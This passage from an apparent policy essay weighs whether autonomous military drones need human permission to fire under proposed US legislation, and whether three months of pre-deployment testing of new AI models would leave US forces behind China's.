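This objection is most persuasive for weapons that must work when the enemy is jamming communications, because a drone that needs permission for every shot cannot fire once it loses its link. But neither Slotkin's bill nor the Senate draft requires that permission, and Cummings's ban would still allow autonomous drones that use narrow classifiers.

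Testing delays the deployment of every new model, but an army that skips it may discover a model's faults in combat. If the Pentagon spent three months testing each new model, its forces would usually still have a better one than China's, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. This assumes that the gap stays the same and that China's forces adopt new models immediately. A three-month delay seems acceptable for targeting but could be too long for cyber operations, where the gap may be much smaller.
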